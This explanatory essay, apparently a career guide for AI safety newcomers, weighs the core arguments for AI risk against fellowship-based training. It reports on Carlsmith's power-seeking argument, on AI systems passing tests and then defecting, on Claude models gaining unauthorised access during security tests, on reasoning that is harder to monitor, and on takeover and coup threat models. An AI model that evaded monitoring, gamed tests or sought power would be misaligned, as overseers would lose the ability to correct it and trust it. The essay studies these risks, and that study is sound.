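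The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the main reasons for the conclusion, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes METR's later tests of public models, which also suggest that progress is fast and becoming harder to measure.

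If the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than two times, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half the progress. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for total progress to double.

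Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a standard economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' work if computing power stays fixed. To triple that rate, the researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Each new method is also harder to find than the last, so keeping up the pace would take a little more than that.

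Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people judge their own productivity poorly and Cotra's figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

METR was measuring progress in making models more capable. Safety research may have sped up less, because much of it lacks a clear score to improve.

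### Can someone who starts now still catch up?

A newcomer who wants to do research has little time if the faster forecasts are right. The move into AI safety typically takes a year or more, so a student who starts in December 2026 would be looking for a job around the end of 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research there could be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

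Employers expect to need more of the kind of researcher that takes longest to train. Iterators used to develop research taste by running many experiments while contributing to someone else's project. If AI runs those experiments, employers have less reason to pay a beginner to learn that way.

These forecasts extend recent trends, which may not last. METR saw nothing that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress, and so could problems that have no clear score.

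Others think human expertise will become more useful as AI improves. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two models. In the additive model, people and AI each contribute some of the research that safety requires, so a newcomer who contributes one unit hardly matters if AI contributes a hundred. In the multiplicative model, people direct and check the AI's work, and the total depends on how well they do it. Someone whose understanding makes those hundred units 10% more useful adds ten units. In that case, what people learn now would be most useful once AI does most of the research.

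A commenter on that post doubted that human supervision would slow research for very long. The commenter expected the obstacle to be that developers can't use their most powerful models safely, and recommended working on scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. Such methods would help with everyone's research problems at once. Someone replied that researchers can't yet measure whether a more powerful model is equally safe to use, and that learning to do so would require the kind of scientific understanding the commenter wanted to put second.

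If the commenter is right, a newcomer should choose a different topic but doesn't have to avoid the field, because scalable oversight is also a safety agenda that needs researchers.

The multiplicative model is less encouraging for beginners, because it favours people who already understand a lot. Another commenter found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer themselves, because otherwise they couldn't tell a good answer from a convincing wrong one. Models have improved a great deal since that discussion in 2025, but the MATS interviewees said much the same about junior engineers.

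On the other hand, AI gives beginners access to experiments that only large teams could once afford. At TasteVal's prices, the $16,000 a month that a MATS fellow can spend on computing would pay for more than 50 runs with Opus 5.5. The same number of runs by human experts would cost around $500,000. A fellow could use the AI runs to test many of her own ideas and find out which were bad much faster than a beginner could in 2024. This might replace some of the practice iterators used to get on the job, but there is no data yet on whether people learn taste as well this way.

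A few newcomers have set agendas quickly. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes how Marius Hobbhahn began doing safety research on the side in 2022 and joined MATS in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest problem was AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and that nobody was testing for it, so he founded Apollo Research to do that. But Hobbhahn had already done a master's degree and part of a PhD in machine learning to prepare, and the article's author hand-picked the success stories.

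Training now to run other people's experiments seems unwise for most people. Learning to choose problems and check what AI produces seems better, though perhaps only for a few years, and the argument for it depends heavily on one small benchmark and an older model. If the fastest forecasts are right, experienced researchers will lose their advantage soon after newcomers do. In that case, the physics student would have more reason to shorten her training than to give up. She would also have more reason to start choosing and defending her own research questions before finishing the engineering courses.

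## What the core arguments are and what counts as understanding them

To choose research questions for their effect on safety, the physics student needs some idea of how AI could cause a catastrophe and where her work might prevent it. The core arguments are the main lines of reasoning for expecting such a catastrophe, and the objections to them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, and both supporters and critics still use this version. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then at Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic (*Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, 2025).

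### An argument in six premises

Carlsmith was worried about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to work out what more computing power would let them do, or what would happen if someone tried to switch them off. Such systems are called "powerful agents" below.

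He then estimated how likely such agents were to cause an existential catastrophe (an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be) by 2070. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful agents | 65% | 65% |
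| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than agents that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

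When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

How Carlsmith divided the argument also affects the result. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the final probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith said he cared less about the final number than about helping people find out where they disagree.

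### Developers will build powerful agents

Carlsmith expected many valuable jobs, such as running a company or managing a series of experiments, to require someone or something that pursues a goal while conditions change. A company whose AI does the whole job has an advantage over one whose AI needs a person to tell it each step. Still, developers might not need powerful agents. Translating a document or classifying a protein takes no long-term planning, and a collection of specialised tools might do most of the useful work in an economy. Carlsmith took this objection seriously and said he would find it a substantial comfort if planning turned out not to be especially useful.

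Since then, developers have built many agents. Models plan and carry out long programming tasks, and in TasteVal the best model chose its experiments more efficiently than human experts. These abilities fall well short of what a model would need to outwit a government, but the first premise's 65% probability by 2070 now looks too low.

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its own models. It rated the risk from AI that automates AI research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the assessment, the company was noticeably less sure of this than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026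 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Training may not give them the intended goals

Developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than programming its goals directly, and this can go wrong in two ways. First, they may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Second, they may reward the right thing, but the model may still learn the wrong goal. For example, if a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, a model rewarded for finding the exit may learn to look for green arrows instead, and nobody will notice until the arrow is somewhere other than the exit.

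Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues objectives its developers didn't intend. Carlsmith distinguishes two standards for avoiding this: full alignment, where a system never acts on unintended objectives in any physically possible situation, and practical alignment, where it never does so in the situations it actually encounters. He thought full alignment would be very difficult, but found the difficulty of practical alignment much harder to judge, because developers can also limit what a system can do and access.

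In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that training will sometimes produce unintended goals but doubts that they will be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The worst examples of misalignment come from very simple systems, while language models have learned a great deal about what people value. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also expects more capable systems, trained in more varied settings, to misunderstand their goals less often.

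Carlsmith had already answered part of this in 2021. He expected advanced AI to understand what people want, but said the difficulty was getting it to want the same thing. If developers trained clever agents to obtain bananas in a world full of people, the agents might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever it earned them bananas. GPT-4o's answer shows that it understood the problem with the tumours, but the answer is weaker evidence of what a more powerful system would do if nobody could stop it.

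People who work on current models report mixed results. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

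Lindsey's remark counts against Thorstad's hope that better training will make good behaviour carry over to new situations. But a character trait that appears in only some conversations is very different from a goal that an AI would disempower humanity to achieve.

The remark matters more for plans to make powerful agents safe. The plan in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) starts by getting an AI to follow instructions in situations where it couldn't succeed at going rogue. The good behaviour then has to carry over to situations where the AI could succeed. Developers can't safely test it in those situations, so they have to rely on knowing how training generalises.

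### Developers may not catch failures in time

Companies have strong reasons not to release dangerous products. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion directly and more in cancelled orders. Weaker AI systems will also probably misbehave before powerful ones do, and Carlsmith expected a good number of these "warning shots" before anything terrible happened.

But a system that behaves badly in testing is unlikely to reach the market. Carlsmith was more worried about systems that are extremely useful and pass their tests. An agent with long-term goals has a reason to behave well until its developers give it more freedom. To do this, it would have to recognise when it is being tested, so *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists an AI's awareness of whether it is in training or deployment as a precondition.

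Even simulated organisms have passed a test in this way. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test and start again afterwards.

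Some people might also use an AI they know to be risky. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are smarter than humans and don't much care about helping them. If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could design a vaccine, many people would want to use them anyway. Others would want to use them to win a war or an election, and anyone who held back might lose to someone who didn't.

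Recent incidents suggest that companies miss some failures even when no AI is trying to hide them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

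These cases don't reveal much about Claude's goals, because it had false information about where it was. They do show that an AI company can take seven months to notice that its model has broken into someone's system.

Catching deliberate deception may also be getting harder. Developers can read the reasoning that many models write down before they answer, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

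All this affects how much we can trust a company's own safety case. In its August assessment, Anthropic argued that hidden, severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely in its models. If such misalignment did exist, it considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Anthropic had raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

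Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

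Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. Their conclusion is reassuring about July 2026 but less so about later models, because companies are working hard to make models more capable.

### Powerful agents could gain power and keep it

An AI with an odd goal would have a reason to seek power over people, because money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. In an OpenAI experiment with simulated hide-and-seek, AI players learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they received rewards only for hiding or finding each other.

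Thorstad thinks that people move too quickly from this idea to a catastrophe, and he distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore try to get power.
- Many would try to get so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the other two don't follow from it. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns how many possible reward functions favour keeping options open, but Thorstad argues that it doesn't establish the third claim either.

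Carlsmith answers a similar objection by arguing that people's restraint depends partly on their circumstances. Most people don't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. An agent far more capable than people might be able to gain power almost that easily.

Thorstad could answer that most people still wouldn't cross the street if it meant the end of humanity. The disagreement therefore depends on training and on how much an AI would care about the people in its way. Thorstad and Carlsmith also require different levels of proof. Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has established that AI would seek catastrophic amounts of power, but Carlsmith needs only a serious chance of it to be worried.

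An agent that wanted power would still have to get it. It might break into computers and copy itself, pay or deceive people into helping, or gain influence by providing valuable services. People would try to stop it, and Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that they would fail even after it had caused $1 trillion of damage. He notes that countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons and avoided human cloning. But AI could improve faster than governments can respond, and copies on an unknown number of computers would be hard to remove. There is little direct evidence about any of this, and breaking into a few systems during a test is much easier than keeping control of them while their owners fight back.

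The last premise, that losing power would be a catastrophe, is the least controversial. Some philosophers still deny it, for example because AI systems might be conscious and create a good world of their own. Carlsmith accepts that it may one day be right for people to share power with AI, but he wants them to choose that knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

### A catastrophe without misaligned AI

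Carlsmith deliberately left out disasters in which AI does what someone wants and that person is the problem. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular catastrophe could come about, and one for an extreme concentration of power might go like this:

1. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to take part.
2. AI becomes able to do most of their work.
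3. The AI obeys a small group, such as a company's leaders or a head of government.
4. That group uses it to take control and then to stop anyone from removing them.

Reliable AI makes a coup easier, because an AI with goals of its own might disobey. The strongest reason to doubt that a coup would succeed is that no group is likely to have the only powerful AI. Rival companies, courts and other countries would resist, and developers could train their models to refuse to help. But a group whose AI speeds up its research could get far ahead of its rivals, and METR has already found signs of such a speed-up at Anthropic. Whoever controls the training can also train a model not to refuse, or secretly make it loyal to them.

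A third core argument is that people who use AI to make chemical or biological weapons need only get past a model's safeguards, which can fail undetected. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that one of the company's filters had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed it.

### How doubts about the premises lead to different agendas

Two people can agree on the total risk but disagree about where it comes from. Suppose one gives the third premise in Carlsmith's table 80% and the fifth 20%, the other does the reverse, and both accept his remaining numbers. Both get a total of about 5%. The first expects developers to build dangerous agents but trusts society to contain them. The second expects alignment to go fairly well but thinks a serious failure would be very hard to reverse.

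Even the separate probabilities don't settle what to work on, because halving any one of them halves the total. The reason for a doubt is more helpful, since it suggests where danger remains and what research could still change. Here is how the physics student's doubts might affect her choice:

| What she doubts | Her reason | What she might favour | What would matter less to her |
|---|---|---|---|
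| Developers will build powerful agents | Specialised tools will be enough | Stopping people from misusing those tools, and measuring how well models plan | Theories about agents far beyond human ability |
| Training will give them bad goals | Good behaviour will carry over to new situations | Rules about who may command powerful AI | New training methods for better goals |
| Developers will miss failures | Tests and monitoring will find them | Making companies act on what they find | More ways of detecting bad behaviour |
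| Agents could gain and keep power | People could always shut them down | Reducing everyday harms from unreliable AI | Plans for containing a hostile AI |
| A small group could use AI to seize power | Several rivals will have equally good AI | Alignment, and preventing conflict between the rivals | Protection against secret loyalties |

The table works only if her reasons hold without further effort. If she thinks monitoring will catch failures because researchers are going to improve it, that is a reason to help improve it, and the third row would mislead her. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest that much of this work still needs doing. Someone who expects people to contain a rogue AI should likewise ask who is building the means to do so.

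Research teams change their agendas for reasons like these. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete understanding of how neural networks work. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help within 6 to 18 months, partly because reading models' written reasoning may stop being a reliable way to catch problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes how Google DeepMind's team made a similar move in 2025, from reverse-engineering models to solving practical safety problems with measurable progress. A student who knew only that interpretability is "good for safety" could not tell which of these approaches to pursue.

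### Degrees of understanding

People can know these arguments to very different degrees:

- At the lowest degree, the student can repeat a conclusion. She says that AI might escape human control, but can't explain why.
- With a sketch of the argument, she can say that training might give an AI the wrong goals and that it might then seek power. She hasn't noticed how many steps this leaves out.
- She may also know which steps she takes on trust. She can list the premises, explain some of them, and name the people she is relying on for the rest.
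- At the highest degree, she can rebuild the argument on a blank page, without looking anything up. She can defend each step, give the best objection to it and say what evidence would change her mind.

How well she understands the argument affects what she can do with new evidence. Suppose she reads Lindsey's remark that alignment training often generalises poorly. If she can only repeat the argument's conclusion, she can't tell whether the remark matters. If she can sketch the argument, she can tell that the remark is bad news. If she knows what she takes on trust, she can see that it affects the premise about training, for which she may have been relying on a more optimistic researcher. If she can rebuild the argument, she can also explain why the remark should worry her only moderately, since failing to change a model's character everywhere is different from giving it a dangerous goal.

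Someone can understand the argument without agreeing with it. Thorstad can clearly reconstruct it, for example, but he rejects it. Someone who understands the argument may also know one premise thoroughly and take another on trust, as most specialists do outside their own subject.

### Proof sketches and marked gaps

In mathematics, a proof deals with every detail, while a proof sketch only indicates why a result should be true. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris uses this distinction to describe how he came to the field. He was first convinced by a sketch, roughly that superintelligence would be a big deal and that nobody knew how to choose a good goal for it. He later noticed that it skipped three objections. AI might become powerful gradually, giving people time to learn from weaker systems. Some other upheaval, such as a totalitarian state using new technology, might come first.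 And it might be too early for technical research to help.

Shlegeris thinks all three have good answers, and ten years later he still accepted the conclusion. He thinks his mistake was not realising that he had only a sketch of the argument. Someone who mistakes a sketch for a proof may repeat the argument where it doesn't apply, or fail to notice when a good objection has refuted it.

He borrows a remedy from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove C by showing that A is true, that A implies B, and that B implies C. She hasn't yet worked out why A implies B, so she writes "sorry" in place of that proof. Lean accepts the step for the moment and checks whether C follows from the rest. She can then replace each "sorry" with a real proof, or break it into smaller steps with their own "sorry"s.

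Shlegeris suggests treating beliefs about AI in the same way. A person can write "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" beside a step and go on believing it, but she then knows to reconsider it if she finds evidence against Bostrom's reasoning or reliability. People have to look for these gaps themselves, because nothing flags them the way Lean flags every "sorry" in a proof.

Here is how the physics student might write out the case for her project on filtering training data:

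1. Developers train new models on text that older models wrote. She has checked this.
2. Some older model has a harmful tendency that its developers missed. *Sorry:* she trusts METR and others who say that current tests could miss one.
3. The new model picks up the tendency, even from filtered data. She has read the owl experiment and followed the reasoning, at least for models that share a base model.
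4. The tendency is serious enough to contribute to a catastrophe. *Sorry:* she has seen no evidence that long-term goals spread in this way.
5. The developers of the new model don't notice it before release. *Sorry:* she relies on Lindsey's account of how monitoring is getting harder.
6. A better filter would have removed it. *Sorry:* she had simply assumed this.
7. Her research on filters therefore makes a catastrophe less likely.

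The gap in step 6 is the most useful one to find. In the others she relies on experts or knows what evidence is missing, but here she hadn't realised she was assuming anything. Her evidence counts against the assumption, because the tendencies spread even when the researchers filtered the data rigorously. She might first test whether any filter could work. Or she might drop filters and study how developers could use different base models for the old and new systems, since the effect disappeared when the base models differed.

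Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how their project would make powerful AI easier to align if it went as well as possible. The researcher hadn't really thought about it. If they had written out the steps, they would have faced the question before starting the project.

Unlike a mathematical proof, an argument about AI can have a doubtful step and still justify some concern, which is why Carlsmith gives his premises probabilities. Shlegeris also prefers to reach most conclusions about the real world by weighing many separate arguments, so that one mistake doesn't invalidate the conclusion. The student could do this too. If long-term goals turned out not to spread through training data, her case would fail at step 4. But someone trying to seize power might still use innocent-looking data to plant a secret loyalty in a model, which could give her a reason to continue the project that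 doesn't depend on AI developing bad goals by accident.

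## Whether to understand the arguments before joining a fellowship

The physics student found the weakest step in her case by writing it out before she ran any experiments. She could instead have joined a fellowship and hoped to notice it along the way. The better choice depends on how much she would learn at the fellowship and what she would lose by waiting to join.

### The argument for understanding first

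The case for learning the core arguments before joining goes like this:

1. AI safety has no settled paradigm, meaning that researchers don't share a view of which problems matter and what counts as progress.
2. The results of a project say little about whether it made a catastrophe less likely.
3. So researchers who can't explain the danger can't tell useful projects from useless ones.
4. Fellowships leave little time to learn to explain it.
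5. Newcomers should therefore learn this before they join.

Dave Banerjee made most of this argument in a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He took the usual route himself, through ARENA, SPAR and a summer at GovAI. According to his MATS profile, he has also been a research manager at ERA, another fellowship, and now works on concentration of power at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

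Banerjee compares AI safety with chemistry. A chemist can do good work without deeply understanding why chemistry matters, because chemistry is a mature field. It is usually enough to learn what is known, find out what isn't, and do experiments on that. In AI safety, the basic questions are still open and researchers rarely find out whether their work helped.

Banerjee wants fellows to be able to explain at least one threat model to an intelligent outsider by the end of their fellowship, and he asks programmes to make time for this. But he doesn't argue that they should understand the arguments before joining, so someone could accept everything he says and still tell the student to apply now.

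### What Banerjee learned from about 75 fellows

Banerjee has talked one-to-one with roughly 75 fellows at ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal, sometimes about careers or research and sometimes just casually. In some of these conversations, the fellow began asking how hard alignment is, or how bad an extreme concentration of power would be. Banerjee would admit that he struggled with these questions too, and that this bothered him because so much research depends on the answers.

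He came to think that a large fraction of fellows couldn't explain a threat model in detail or predict what a leading researcher would say about a new question. He said the typical fellow will "absorb the vibes, pick a project, execute, produce output".

Banerjee presents this as an impression. He didn't test anyone or say how many of the 75 fitted the description. Most of them worked on governance, and he is less sure about technical researchers. He also says the description fits him, so he may be projecting. Predicting a leading researcher's views is also a high standard, and many productive researchers might fail it.

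*Two Buckets*, a post by an organiser of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, also describes the shock of meeting smart people on expensive programmes who had poor arguments for why their work mattered. Some years earlier, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that few people could give an argument for working on AI risk that he didn't find obviously flawed. The problem therefore fairly likely exists, but nobody knows how common it is. A programme could easily find out by asking fellows to write down one threat model in their first week and another in their last.

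### Why fellows don't learn the arguments during the programme

Banerjee gives four reasons. The most obvious is time, since 8 to 12 weeks is barely enough to get a research project going.

Another reason to understand the arguments before joining is that a mentor usually takes on a fellow to work on the mentor's own agenda, and a fellow who spends three weeks questioning that agenda isn't doing what they agreed to do. Banerjee adds that quite a few mentors let fellows do more or less what they want, so this depends on the mentor.

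Fellows also need something to show employers, and a paper is easier to put on a CV than a better understanding of when alignment is hard. The pressure to produce a paper may be weaker than fellows think, because employers also rely heavily on mentors' recommendations, and a mentor who talks to a fellow every week can tell whether the fellow understands the problem. But mentors also want to see finished work, so a fellow can't replace the project with reading.

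The last reason is embarrassment. Few people on a selective fellowship about AI risk want to tell their mentor "idk why ASI [artificial superintelligence] poses an existential risk". Banerjee suspects that the most confused fellows are the least likely to say so. If he is right, programme staff will underestimate the problem, and each confused fellow will think that everyone else understands. One reader suggested saying "I don't know *if*" instead of "I don't know *why*", which leaves open whether ASI poses an existential risk and is probably easier to say.

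Some people also avoid the arguments because they find them upsetting, which a longer fellowship wouldn't fix. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* attributes its author's earlier dismissal of the more extreme fears about AI to a lack of technical understanding and a wish for an "emotionally tolerable position".

These pressures are a reason to study the arguments before joining, when the student doesn't have to please a mentor or impress colleagues. But she would also have fewer experts to argue with, since she is much more likely to meet them in a fellowship.

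### Do the premises hold?

Evidence that the field lacks a settled paradigm is easy to find. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic that shows five levels of difficulty, and argues that disagreement about the right level explains much of the wide variation in experts' views. If alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme, governments and companies should spend far more on it, but if it is close to impossible, the only sensible policy is to stop building more powerful AI. Researchers at opposite ends of this scale would give the student very different advice.

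Researchers agree more within a single agenda. People who study hidden traits in training data mostly agree on what a good experiment looks like, even if they disagree about whether the topic deserves a year of work. The student can therefore learn to do good experiments from her mentor without deciding whether the topic is worth that time, but that won't help her choose a mentor.

Researchers also get only weak feedback. Boaz Barak of OpenAI writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that as models have become more capable, they have also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of how they should behave. He adds that the improvement isn't enough to match the higher stakes. Researchers can therefore see whether a method improves today's models, but not whether it will work on a model that could disempower people,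 which is the result the student cares about most.

The third premise, that people who can't explain the danger can't pick useful projects, is the most doubtful, partly because a simple explanation doesn't help much in picking one. One reader told Banerjee that there was nothing deep or confusing about the danger, because if people build something that is smarter than any human, pursues goals, learns from experience and is cheap to copy, it will outcompete them. That may be a good reason to worry, but the student can't use it to choose between filtering training data and monitoring models, because it doesn't show which step either would prevent. She would need something closer to her seven-step case.

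Even people who understand the danger well can choose badly. Richard Ngo, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, gives an example in *What just happened?* (2026). In 2021, John Schulman was leading OpenAI's work on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him explaining that this could count as alignment work, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

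Ngo thinks it is easy to find a reason why almost any project reduces risk, because the future could go in so many ways. People who want money, status or a feeling of importance can choose the scenario that suits them. Someone who knows the arguments well might be even better at finding such a reason. Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and the account relies partly on memories of colleagues' reasoning. It is therefore weak evidence that the WebGPT researchers made a mistake, but better evidence that people can defend a project on safety grounds without a reliable way to check that defence.

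A commenter on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, another post in Ngo's series, went further and blamed people's general weakness at strategy and philosophy. The commenter's example was MIRI, a research institute that had worried about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. For years it planned to have a small team, with perhaps one philosopher, build a self-improving friendly AI.

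This doesn't mean fellows are safer if they don't understand the arguments. The WebGPT researchers at least had an argument that others could examine, while a fellow who has no argument for a project can't notice when the reasoning behind it fails. Understanding the danger probably helps people reject some bad projects, but much less than the third premise suggests.

### Learning through research

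Banerjee accepts that many researchers develop their best intuitions while doing research. Hobbhahn, for example, settled on the agenda for Apollo Research only once he was at MATS. Banerjee thinks a fellowship that pushes people to produce papers is probably better than one that produces "30 deeply confused people and zero papers", but he asks for more balance between the two.

In the advanced course *Alignment 201 curriculum* (2022), Ngo similarly tells readers not to assume any consensus about which research directions are useful, and recommends that they develop their own views. But Ngo also advises most people to wait until they have significantly more machine learning experience before reading the whole course, and thinks engineering or research projects should usually come first early in their careers.

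Ngo's advice counts against delaying a first project until after years of theory, but much less against learning the basics first, since Ngo assumed that readers had already taken the introductory course and courses on deep learning and reinforcement learning. The advice also dates from 2022, when newcomers needed to write most of their own code.

Doing research would also help the student answer some questions but not others. She could learn from experiments how traits pass between models and whether the effect survives a stricter filter. She wouldn't learn from them whether a developer would use her filter or whether the traits that spread are dangerous enough to matter, and she could do excellent experiments for a year without thinking about either question.

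### The "two buckets" view

*Two Buckets* argues that many people don't need to understand the arguments. The first bucket is people who "get it", such as Hobbhahn and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. They have detailed threat models, can compare research directions and can decide what to prioritise. The second bucket is "cracked" people, which is slang for exceptionally skilled. A computer science student who might otherwise join a trading firm could do excellent technical work on AI safety without a view on what the field should prioritise.

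On this view, people who get it should set the direction and cracked people should follow it. Cracked people should take an entry-level programme such as SPAR and start work, without studying threat models or doing a long series of fellowships. They need computing power, access to researchers and well-defined projects. "You cannot philosophise them into good strategic takes", the post says, and most talented mathematicians want to do mathematics anyway. So it doesn't matter if some fellows can't explain why their project is important, as long as someone competent chose it.

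This division of labour makes a lot of sense if people who can judge agendas are rare, because it lets their judgement guide other people's work as well as their own. Someone who followed Barnes into testing dangerous capabilities could have been very useful without being able to defend each step of the argument for it.

The same post also gives a good reason for doubt. It says that many people keep working on things they don't expect to succeed because the results are easy to publish, and that more of them should stop and reassess. But a researcher who has never learned what the work was for will find that hard. If the student's filters turn out not to work, her mentor may tell her to stop. But a mentor who is busy or attached to the project may not, and she would then have to notice for herself.

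Newcomers also don't always know which kind of work suits them. A reader of *Two Buckets* thought the line between the buckets was less sharp than the post suggested, and that technical people should spend at least some time on threat models and strategy. The reader guessed that some people with good strategic judgement end up following others without realising what they could contribute. A programme that never asks technical fellows to think about strategy won't find these people.

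The post raises doubts about its own argument, mostly in footnotes. The first bucket may already be fairly full, in which case the field mainly needs more exceptionally skilled people. The post also calls the division into two buckets "suspiciously convenient". A newcomer who plans to spend a career in the second bucket is relying on employers continuing to want people for work that AI is taking over.

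*Two Buckets* makes an exception for policy, where people need to understand the threats and also know how to deal with institutions and build coalitions. Banerjee also endorses his argument more strongly for governance researchers. A policy researcher who advises a government to require a safety test has to explain what the test is supposed to prevent, often to people who disagree. Since the two posts agree about governance, their disagreement is about how much an engineer or mathematician needs to know.

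### What courses and fellowships ask for

One of the field's main introductory courses began with a reading group in Cambridge. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't return, while experienced members grew tired of explaining the same ideas. Ngo then designed a curriculum for beginners. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes it as accessible to people who don't know machine learning, and says that a recent round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

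Ngo apparently came to regret making the course so accessible. A commenter in a later discussion recalled a tweet in which Ngo called this a mistake and said that, given another chance, the course would have included "punishing problem sets that alienate most people". The quoted words are the commenter's, who wasn't sure of remembering the tweet correctly. Ngo joined the discussion to help people find the tweet and didn't dispute the summary.

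Hard problem sets would select people for persistence and technical ability, not for understanding why AI might be dangerous. Another person in that discussion knew some extremely smart people who were good at hard problems but hadn't thought much about which solutions would help. They might have solved the problem sets easily and then chosen the wrong project.

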